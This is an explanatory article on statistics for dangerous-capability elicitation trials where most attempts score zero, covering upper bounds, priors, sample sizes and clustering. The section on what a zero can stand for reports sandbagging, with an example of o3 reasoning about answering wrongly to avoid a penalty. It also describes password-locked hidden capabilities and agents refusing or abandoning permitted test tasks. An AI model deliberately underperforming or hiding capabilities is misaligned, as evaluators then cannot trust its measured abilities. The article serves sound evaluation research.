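# Statistical handling of zero-heavy outcomes in dangerous-capability elicitation trials

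## What is an elicitation trial, and why are most of its outcomes zero?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. Developers and government institutes run these tests to judge whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. In the experimental part, called the elicitation trial, testers set a task, try to get the best possible performance from the model (or from people using it), and score every attempt at the end. In many of these trials, most attempts score exactly zero, which makes several routine statistical methods, including the ordinary error bar, misleading.

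*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the purpose of the evaluation as measuring how far the model moves a given actor towards a given harm, beyond what the actor's existing tools allow. On this view, a high score alone does not show this. An actor who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges, so the same model may matter a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory and hardly at all to a novice.

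### Elicitation

A model's answer to a plain question, without tools, is often a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them at the level the evaluation needs. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the main techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line and internet access, or have it draft several answers and keep the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop and feeds the result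 of each action back to it. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A trial with careless elicitation may therefore, in effect, test a much weaker model.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to reveal a capability only when given a password, then tried to recover the capability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. When the models used a stronger form of concealment, called circuit-breaking, only fine-tuning and training them not to refuse succeeded.

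In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that tests frontier models, wanted testers to try hard enough to find the capabilities a model could reach with a plausible amount of later enhancement, since people who steal or download a model can modify it. One developer's safety framework, reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly ties the effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. A success rate therefore always describes a model together with its tools, prompts and budget. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. For example, a scaffold that drafts ten answers and submits the best one has made one attempt.

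In most elicitation trials the model makes the attempts. In an uplift trial people make them, some with AI assistance and some without, and the testers compare the groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI works alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a participant did anything beyond passing on the model's output. They measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the system has made an incapable person capable. That interpretation is right only if unaided ability is truly zero. In a small trial an unaided group with some ability can easily score zero by bad luck, and a single assisted success then makes the ratio infinite.

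Model attempts are cheap enough to run by the hundred, but human attempts at laboratory work cost more and can take weeks. CSIS mentions a wet-lab trial with 153 participants that used models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage task.

### A small data set

Suppose testers run one model against four simulated banks, with five attempts at each, and score each attempt by how much money the model moves out of the accounts.

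| Task | Attempts | Successes | Success sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | $400, $1,000 |
| B | 5 | 1 | $4,600 |
| C | 5 | 0 | – |
| D | 5 | 0 | – |
| All | 20 | 3 | $6,000 in total |

The **success rate** is the probability that one attempt succeeds under stated conditions. Nobody observes it directly. The observed share, 3 of 20 or 15%, is an estimate of it. The **success size** is how much a successful attempt achieved, on a scale where failure is zero, and its mean here is $6,000 / 3 = $2,000. The **overall mean** averages over all attempts with the zeros included, $6,000 / 20 = $300, and it always equals the product of the other two:

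overall mean = success rate × mean success size = 0.15 × $2,000 = $300.

A model that took $300 on every attempt would have the same overall mean as one that took $6,000 once in twenty attempts, though they pose quite different threats. An outcome is **zero-heavy** if it is exactly zero in most attempts, as it is in 17 of these 20. Tasks C and D each have an **all-zero record**.

The **estimand** is the quantity that a trial aims to estimate. The table could be used to estimate the success rate on these four banks, the success rate on banks of this general kind, the overall mean, or the success rate that a better-funded team could reach with the same model. NIST, the US standards institute, chooses to estimate "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3, which is accuracy over the wider population of questions that a benchmark's questions represent. Results from only four banks give little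 information about banks in general, even if the model attacks each one many times.

An upper confidence bound or a credible interval can express the uncertainty. An **upper confidence bound** is a limit calculated by a method that, over repeated trials, gives a value below the true rate no more than a stated share of the time. For 3 successes in 20 attempts, the standard exact method gives a 95% upper bound of about 34%. If the true rate were higher than that, three or fewer successes would occur less than 5% of the time. A **credible interval** is a range that contains a stated share of the probability after a prior belief about the rate is updated on the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the 95% credible interval here is about 5% to 36%. We can then say directly that the rate probably lies in that range, but the result depends on the prior, most of all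 when there are few data. Both calculations assume that the 20 attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which the table gives some reason to doubt.

### Why most attempts fail

Testers choose tasks that models mostly fail, because a danger threshold is interesting only while nobody knows whether a model has crossed it. The tasks are therefore near or beyond the limit of what current models can do. Once models routinely solve a task, it no longer distinguishes between them, so testers call it saturated and look for harder ones. Zeros therefore keep appearing even in cyber security, where the length of task that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, according to CSIS.

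Harmful tasks also tend to require many steps in sequence. If a task has ten steps and the model passes each with probability 0.8, it passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 0.6 per step, the probability is 0.6%. Raising the per-step probability from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the success rate roughly eighteenfold, so moderate gains on each step can take a model from almost no successes to a fair number. These figures assume that steps are independent and that the model gets no second tries. Real agents can often go back and repair a failed step, which makes the figures too pessimistic.

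Budgets cut off many attempts that were still making progress. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, two of the ten task families analysed had 29 and 24 time-outs in which agents had already reached a partly correct state. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the performance of cyber-security agents kept rising with the logarithm of the tokens (units of text) they could use, across several orders of magnitude. All-or-nothing scoring gives a zero both to an agent that ran out of budget after finishing nine steps of ten and to an agent that did nothing.

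### What a recorded zero can stand for

The simplest cause of a zero is a real failure by the model, such as misunderstanding a technical point or losing track of something it had found an hour earlier. Many zeros have other causes, which testers usually discover by reading the logs.

Refusals are a common cause of zeros. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string. They ran each challenge ten times, giving 400 pass-or-fail results, and the scores were unexpectedly low. In the transcripts, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these cases, so the team had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups: honest tries, partial refusals that still made progress, indirect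 refusals in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, and persistent refusals in which it never began. Some agents abandoned a challenge, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. Dubois and colleagues counted these as indirect refusals, which is a judgement call because such claims are sometimes true.

An audit by Kirgis and colleagues of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark with no dangerous content, shows how often this can be true. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and faults in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent solves a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty half. Part of this difference arises because the audit used very low success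 rates as one sign of a faulty task, but half the benchmark was still producing almost nothing but zeros. Missing tools have a similar effect in other benchmarks, and UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both tool faults and refusals among 6,390 transcripts of its own tests.

A participant who withdraws from an uplift trial after a week has not failed the task, though a score sheet that records only completions will show a zero. The nearest equivalent for models is a crashed or aborted run. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents that probe networks for weaknesses, does not count aborted trials as agent failures. It uses "stall" only for a trial that ends without success after a sustained period of no progress, and reviewers must point to the part of the transcript that supports the label.

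The most awkward possible cause of a zero is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues include an example in which OpenAI's o3 model, in its reasoning, proposes to answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. A model that does this may have the full capability and still score zero. Reading the logs helps only if the model leaves some trace of the plan in them.

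Statisticians call a zero a **sampling zero** if the attempt could have succeeded and a **structural zero** if it could not have. If the agent picks the wrong exploit against bank C but would pick the right one on some other run, the zero is a sampling zero. If the server for bank D never started, all five of its zeros are structural, and more attempts would only add more zeros. A model that completely lacks the skill also produces structural zeros, which are what the trial is meant to detect. In the table, these look identical to the zeros from a dead server.

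METR classifies failures more practically, by whether they can be easily fixed. "Spurious" failures, which include refusals, crashes, truncated instructions and wrongly set time limits, have an easy general fix. Testers should fix them and rerun the attempt, work around them, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix and remain in the results. Between these are "tradeoffs", which involve habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. METR offered this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet tested the categories.

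The same event can fall into different categories depending on the estimand. Suppose an attempt hits its token limit. If the trial measures what the model achieves within that limit, the zero is an ordinary failure. But if the trial is meant to measure what the model could do for an attacker with ten times the budget, the limit may have made success impossible. Similarly, refusals are valid outcomes for a question about the public product, where another run might have gone ahead, but they carry almost no information about a stolen copy whose new owner has trained the refusals away. Withdrawals fit neither category well, because the outcome is missing and has been recorded as zero. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise by national AI institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in their tests of fraud and data leakage by marking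 responses they could not assess, such as technical failures, as "NA". Counting such cases as true failures biases the estimates, and the bias depends on how many there are.

### The interval of zero width

Even when every zero is a genuine failure, the usual error bar, the mean plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable. For a success rate, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of successes and n is the number of attempts. Across all 20 attempts in the table, p is 0.15 and the standard error is about 0.08, so the interval runs from −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates. On task D, p is 0, so the standard error is √(0 × 1/5) = 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The formula estimates uncertainty from the spread in the data, and identical zeros have no spread, so the interval would be the same after five thousand failures. The dollar amounts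 for task D give the same result. If the true success rate is 5%, a trial of 20 independent attempts has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of producing no successes, and the interval would then be 0 to 0. A nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true rate more than a third of the time. Exact upper bounds, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, stay above zero even when every attempt fails.

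### Whether, and how often

A trial may ask whether a capability exists at all, or how often it appears. One genuine success shows that the capability exists under the conditions tested, however many zeros surround it. To find one, testers can keep improving the prompts and tools until something works, as long as they then read the successful transcript closely to check that the success is genuine. Kirgis and colleagues report cyber-security agents that found the answers to their challenges in online blogs. Failures can't prove that a capability is absent, but they do limit how large the success rate is likely to be.

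To estimate how often a model succeeds, testers have to count every attempt, keep the conditions fixed and decide how to treat each kind of zero. They also have to tune their prompts on separate tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An attacker's chance of success then depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate. If the success rate is 15% and attempts are independent, an intruder who can make five attempts unnoticed has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who would be exposed by the first failure has a 15% chance. The chance that all five attempts succeed is below one in ten thousand.

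## If every attempt fails, how high could the success rate still be?

In the example of the four simulated banks, the model failed all five attempts on task D. If its true success rate there were 20%, it would fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the five failures don't rule out that rate. At a true rate of 50%, the probability drops to 3%. The highest rate that remains plausible after five failures is between 20% and 50%, and testers can calculate it exactly.

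### The exact bound and the rule of three

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a small risk of error, α, usually 5%, and find the rate at which an all-zero record has exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For task D, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. If the attempts share a feature that makes them fail together, the true bound is higher.

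Taking logarithms gives an approximation simple enough to do mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 for cases such as a surgeon who has not yet had a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for samples of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the approximation is noticeably too high.

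| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a model succeeding one time in four. To cut that upper bound tenfold, testers need about ten times as many attempts.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The exact bound is compatible with that view because it applies only under the conditions of the trial. If someone later finds a better prompt, the earlier failures put no limit on its success rate.

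### After a few successes

The same reasoning works for a trial with k successes. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would occur with probability α. For 20 attempts, the bound is 13.9% after no successes, 21.6% after one, 28.3% after two and 34.4% after three. In long trials, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one success and 6.3 after two, so a single success in 1,000 attempts raises the bound only from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

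A lower bound comes from the opposite calculation, the rate at which k or more successes would occur with probability α. Statistical software usually prints both limits as a two-sided 95% interval, with a 2.5% risk at each end. After ten failures, the upper limit of this interval is 30.8%, compared with 25.9% for the one-sided bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the two-sided version to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. In Anthropic's test, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, an observed rate of 1.2% with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

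Clopper-Pearson intervals keep their promise at every possible true rate, and the price is that they are usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a common alternative. Like the ordinary error bar, it uses standard errors, but it calculates them from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed share. An observed share of zero therefore no longer gives an interval of zero width. After n failures, the upper limit is the rate p that lies exactly z standard errors above zero, so p = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which rearranges to

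p = z² / (n + z²).

The Wilson interval uses z = 1.96 for two-sided 95% confidence, which gives an upper limit of 27.8% after ten failures. For 4 successes in 328 attempts, the interval is 0.48% to 3.09%, and its upper end is practically the same as that of the exact interval. The Wilson method is less safe as a one-sided 95% bound when every attempt fails. With z = 1.645, 20 failures give a limit of 11.9%. But a model with a true success rate of 12% fails 20 times in a row 7.8% of the time, so at that rate the limit is too low more often than the intended 5%. The exact bound is the better choice for supporting a claim that a dangerous capability is rare.

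### Priors when there are no successes

To compute a credible interval, statisticians usually express their prior belief about the success rate as a Beta(a, b) distribution, which behaves roughly like an earlier record of a successes and b failures. After n new failures, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. After n failures, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which equals the exact bound for n + 1 failures. At n = 10 this limit is 23.8%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), places more weight near 0 and 1, and its 95% limit at n = 10 is 17.1%. A third standard choice, Beta(0, 0), weights the ends so heavily that if every attempt fails, it assigns all the probability to a rate of zero.

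Statisticians call all three priors "noninformative", but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) rejects that label for all-zero records. The choice of prior strongly affects the answer when there are no successes, though it would hardly matter with plenty of successes and failures. All three priors are also symmetric, so they put half their probability on rates above 50%, which few people would believe about a rare event.

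Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes serious reactions in 15 patients per 10,000, and the first 167 patients to receive a new dye have none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead assume that the new dye probably resembles the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these beliefs, and updating it with the 167 results gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

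That is a sixteenfold reduction, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.042. With the same number of failures but a = 1, the limit would be about 1.5%. Few experts could say whether their prior belief amounts to 0.042 of a past success or a whole one. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes working out which priors would change the conclusion and asking the expert only whether those are plausible. Suppose a model fails ten times and the testers want to claim that its success rate is below 10%. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the 95% limit falls below 10% only if b is at least 18.4, which means expecting a success rate of about 5% or less before the trial. If the expert finds that belief too optimistic, the claim isn't supported, and the expert hasn't had to name a prior.

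Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior. They show that it is one of only two common noninformative priors that agree with the rule of three, and that Clopper-Pearson is the only popular non-Bayesian method that does. The Jeffreys limit is much less cautious. After ten failures in ten attempts it is 17.1%, but a model with a true rate just above that would still fail all ten about 15% of the time.

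For dangerous capabilities, the uniform prior or the exact bound is a better default than a prior based on earlier models. Data on an old dye can be a good guide to a similar new one, but developers build each new model to be more capable than the last, so its predecessors' failures are weak evidence that it will fail too. Developers also have a stake in the result, and an optimistic prior could let a model pass after only ten failed attempts. Outside reviewers can still use informative priors if they show how the estimate changes under other priors.

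Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious bound as an input to another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at up to 3/13,000, which gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate looked cautious but made the disorder seem less likely. Likewise, if nobody in the unaided group of an uplift trial succeeds and analysts treat the upper bound as that group's actual success rate, the AI's contribution looks smaller than it probably is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying bounds together compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%.

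Unlike an upper bound, a Bayesian calculation can estimate the chance of success if somebody else makes as many attempts as the testers did. Under the uniform prior, the chance of no successes in another n attempts is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about half. An attacker who repeats the full failed trial therefore has nearly an even chance of at least one success. Under the Jeffreys prior, that chance is about 30%. Tuyl and colleagues criticise people who use the rule of three to forecast that a second experiment of the same size will produce at most three events. The rule's limit of three applies to the average number of events, and the actual number varies around that average. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "rule of four" for the forecast.

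### How many attempts a negative claim needs

Before a trial, testers can turn the calculation round. They choose the rate that would worry them and ask how many attempts would make an all-zero record unlikely at that rate. The chance falls below 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Ruling out a success rate of 10% or higher with 95% confidence takes 29 attempts, all of them failures. For 1%, it takes 299, and for 0.1%, about 2,995. Testers are trying to avoid what Kaur calls false certification, a clean record from a model whose true success rate is at the level of concern. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the probability of false certification is 0.5% if the true rate is 1%, but 59% if it is 0.1%.

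*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats such claims as one-sided hypothesis tests. The testers set a safety threshold p₀ and assume that the true success rate is at or above it. They reject that assumption only if as few successes as they observed would be improbable at a rate of p₀. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a small trial with no successes leaves the assumption of safety in place.

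The test can also fail a safe model. Suppose p₀ is 1% and the model's true success rate is 0.1%. In 299 attempts, the model has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, which would fail the test because the plan allows no successes. A plan with 473 attempts can allow one success at the same 5% risk of error, and the safe model then passes 92% of the time. The testers must choose the plan beforehand. One success would prove that the capability exists, but the trial would still support the claim that it appears in fewer than 1% of attempts.

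Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered trial has too little chance of supporting its claim even when the claim is true. Ten attempts, for example, have no chance of showing that the success rate is below 10%, because the upper bound is still 25.9% even if all ten fail. But where a policy gives no number, someone has to infer the threshold from its wording, and a trial that is too small for a 1% threshold may be large enough for 10%.

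### Comparing two low rates

Kaur asks how far an all-zero record should move someone who is deciding between two particular rates. The answer is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the record at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. After 520 failures, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the record did not favor either rate. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. The record does rule out rates above 0.57% with 95% confidence, but both rates in the comparison are far below that bound, so 520 failures are unsurprising at either.

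The same 520 failures are only 0.07 times as likely at a success rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so they move the odds about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. One success in 520 attempts would still favour 0.5% over 1%, by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to succeed about five times.

If every attempt fails, that is strong evidence against a fairly high success rate but only weak evidence against a very low one. When testers compare a rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, it takes 138 failures to halve the odds on the higher rate. Comparing 0.1% with 0.05% takes 1,386. Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, should want the odds on the higher rate to fall a hundredfold. This takes 915 failures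 when comparing 1% with 0.5%, and about 92,000 when comparing 0.01% with 0.005%.

These figures depend heavily on the comparison rate. Kaur compares 0.1% with half that rate, because developers often claim an improvement of that size, and the odds then halve after 1,386 failures. If the alternative is instead a model that never succeeds, the odds halve after 693. Zero is often the more natural comparison for a claim that a dangerous capability is absent.

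### Can some rates never be certified?

Kaur argues that below a certain success rate, no test of affordable size can give useful evidence of safety. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent attempts, and want a record of all failures to at least halve the odds of a given rate relative to a rate half as large, the lowest rate that meets this standard is about 0.0014%, or one success in 72,000 attempts. Kaur says current evidence does not exclude a rate this low for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but does not claim that any of them has one.

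The arithmetic is right, but the limit depends on how many attempts the budget allows. A hundred thousand short questions may be affordable, but a thousand long cyber-attack runs may already strain the budget, and at a thousand attempts the same limit rises to about 0.14%. The limit is much higher in trials with people. If all 75 participants in one arm of an uplift trial fail, the 95% bound on their success rate is 3.9%.

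Whether such low rates matter depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the true rate is at the limit of one success in 72,000, an attacker who can also make 100,000 attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. An intruder who would be caught at the first failure has only a one in 72,000 chance, which is negligible.

Kaur's own reply to this limit is that testers can choose a better procedure instead of a larger sample. The relevant rates are then how often the procedure succeeds on a model that has the capability (q₁) and how often it appears to succeed on one that does not (q₀). After n failures, the likelihood ratio for having the capability is ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign by a skilled team gives a ratio of 0.11. With fixed prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, reaching that ratio would take about 4,400 failures. If q₁ stayed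 at 90% but q₀ were 85%, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure with q₀ at 10%, because the procedure would usually appear to succeed whether or not the model had the capability.

This reply is a good one, but it depends on q₁, which is hard to measure. To measure it, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. The password-locked models of *The Elicitation Game* could serve, since their makers know what is hidden in them. In that study, prompts could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task only fine-tuning recovered them from the models with the stronger kind of lock. A team that used prompts alone could therefore have a useful q₁ on one kind of task and a q₁ near zero on another, where its failures would be almost no evidence that a model lacks the capability.

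Uncertainty about q₁ also weakens the result. If the team succeeds on the control in nine of ten campaigns, the estimate of q₁ is 90%, but its exact 95% lower bound is 61%. With q₀ still at 10%, the likelihood ratio after one failed campaign could be 0.44 instead of 0.11. Kaur adds that a campaign counts as one attempt, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the last. The measured q₁ is too high if the tested model recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the control does not.

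### Stopping early

Testers can't safely recalculate the exact bound after every attempt and stop once the answer looks clear. Suppose they stop as soon as the 95% bound drops below 10%, which first happens after 29 attempts with no successes, 46 with one or 61 with two. If the true rate is exactly 10%, each of these results on its own has less than a 5% probability, but the chance of reaching one of them is about 9%.

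A sequential test accounts for checking the results repeatedly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt. The following example tests a worrying rate of 10% against an acceptable rate of 1%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

1. Start the ratio at 1. It compares the probability of the results so far at a rate of 1% with their probability at 10%, so a high ratio favours the safer model.
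2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1.
4. Stop and conclude that the rate is low if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. Stop and conclude that it is high if the ratio falls to 1/19, or about 0.053. Otherwise, make another attempt.

If a model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 19 after 31 failures. If it fails twelve times and then succeeds, the ratio rises to 3.1 and then falls to 0.31. With no further successes, the ratio takes 44 more failures to reach 19, and the test ends at attempt 57. If the model instead fails four more times and then succeeds again at attempt 18, the ratio drops to 0.046 and the testers stop with the worrying conclusion.

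The smallest fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs 61 attempts and allows up to two successes. If the true rate is 1%, the sequential test takes about 40 attempts on average, about a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. These savings are relative to a fixed-size test that also protects safe models from an unlucky success. Testers who are sure that a model will never succeed could plan for 29 attempts with no successes allowed, two fewer than the 31 in the sequential test.

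Confidence sequences are more flexible because testers can stop whenever they like. Testers update an interval after every attempt, using a method that ensures, with a stated probability, that all of the intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build such sequences for a fixed set of questions, using results from earlier models and choosing each question to narrow the interval as fast as possible.

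### Several capabilities at once

An institute may want to test ten capabilities and declare each one rare. If every declaration carries a 5% risk of error and all ten capabilities are at the threshold, the chance of at least one false declaration is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections, named after Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each test runs at 0.5%. With a threshold of 1% and no successes, this raises the requirement from 299 attempts per capability to 528. The requirement grows slowly as capabilities are added because it depends on the logarithm of the error risk.

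The Simes test alone is of little use here because it can reject the idea that all ten capabilities are at or above the threshold, but can't show which are below it. Hochberg's procedure, which builds on the Simes test, determines which capabilities can be declared below the threshold. The testers calculate a p-value for each capability, the probability of so few successes if its rate were exactly at the threshold. If the largest p-value is at most 5%, all ten capabilities pass and are declared below the threshold. If not, the testers set that capability aside and require the next largest p-value to be at most 2.5%, then the next at most 1.7%, and so on. Once one capability passes, all those with smaller p-values pass too. Ten capabilities with no successes in 299 attempts each would therefore all pass without any extra attempts. If one capability fails its test, the other nine need 368 attempts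 each.

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses Hochberg's procedure to certify many sizes of quantum computation at once. It notes that the procedure always does at least as well as Bonferroni's correction but is valid only when the tests are independent or positively dependent, an assumption Bonferroni's correction doesn't need. Tests of one model's related skills are plausibly positively dependent, though testers would have to justify that assumption in each case.

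If the institute approves a model only when all ten capabilities pass, it doesn't need a correction. A model with even one capability at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

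## What changes when attempts share tasks and tasks differ in difficulty?

The bounds calculated so far depend on the number of independent attempts, which can be far smaller than the number of attempts in a trial's results table. A 2026 test of AI agents on cryptocurrency thefts is one example.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Most of the flaws came from old public audit reports, so the models may have seen them in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) therefore added 22 real thefts that happened too late to be in any tested model's training data. Each agent had six hours to work on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack,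 and it succeeded only if its transactions left the attacker with a net profit. Five agents attempted all 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

If the 110 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.7%. But five agents attempted each incident, and if one agent fails on an incident, the others may well fail too. If the five always fail or succeed together, the trial contains only 22 independent results and the bound is 12.7%.

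The 12.7% bound holds however closely the agents' results are linked, because at least one of the five must have a success rate at or above their average, and that agent failed on all 22 incidents. The bound does require the incidents to behave like independent draws from a wider population, in this case thefts with a single flaw and recoverable source code, listed in one of two public archives. It also requires that success was possible. All the agents reached their models through the same intermediary service, and Peng and colleagues could not rule out that it sometimes served a different model from the one it advertised.

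Peng and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that 22 incidents provide limited statistical power. Their main contrast still holds under the wider bound of 12.7%, because their best agent scored 61.1% on EVMbench's own exploit tasks. Part of that gap exists because the incident test was stricter, giving no hints and requiring a profit. The results also describe models released by February 2026.

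### The design effect

Attempts on the same task tend to have similar outcomes because some tasks are harder than others. Statisticians call this likeness **clustering**. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate its effect from the ordinary randomness of repeated runs. Suppose a trial has M tasks with N attempts at each. The true success rate p differs between tasks, with average μ and variance τ², and w is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks. The variance of the observed overall success rate is then

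(τ² + w/N) / M.

Running more attempts per task shrinks w/N but doesn't change τ², so repeated attacks on a few tasks reveal little about tasks in general. If the estimand is the success rate on these particular tasks, the τ² term drops out, and testers can make the error as small as they like by running more attempts.

The total variance of a single attempt's outcome is μ(1 − μ), and the share of it that comes from differences between tasks is the **intraclass correlation**, r = τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). It is 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and 1 if the model always or never solves each task. Substituting it into the formula gives

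variance = μ(1 − μ)/(MN) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the bracket is the variance for MN independent attempts. The bracket is the **design effect**, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five attempts per task and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 110 attempts carry about as much information as 37 independent ones.

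### Why an all-zero record can't supply the correlation

To estimate r, analysts compare how much the observed success rates vary between tasks with how much they would vary by chance. In the four-bank example, the model made five attempts at each bank and succeeded 2, 1, 0 and 0 times. A standard calculation gives r ≈ 0.09 and an effective sample size of about 15 instead of 20. That estimate is very weak, because three successes placed at random among the 20 attempts would be at least this unevenly spread 56% of the time.

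When every attempt fails, every task has an observed rate of zero, so there is no spread between tasks to compare. If the true average rate were zero, the record would look like this for any value of r. Routine corrections for clustering fail for the same reason. The cluster bootstrap, for example, repeatedly draws whole tasks from the data with replacement and recalculates the average. Every recalculation gives zero, so the interval has zero width.

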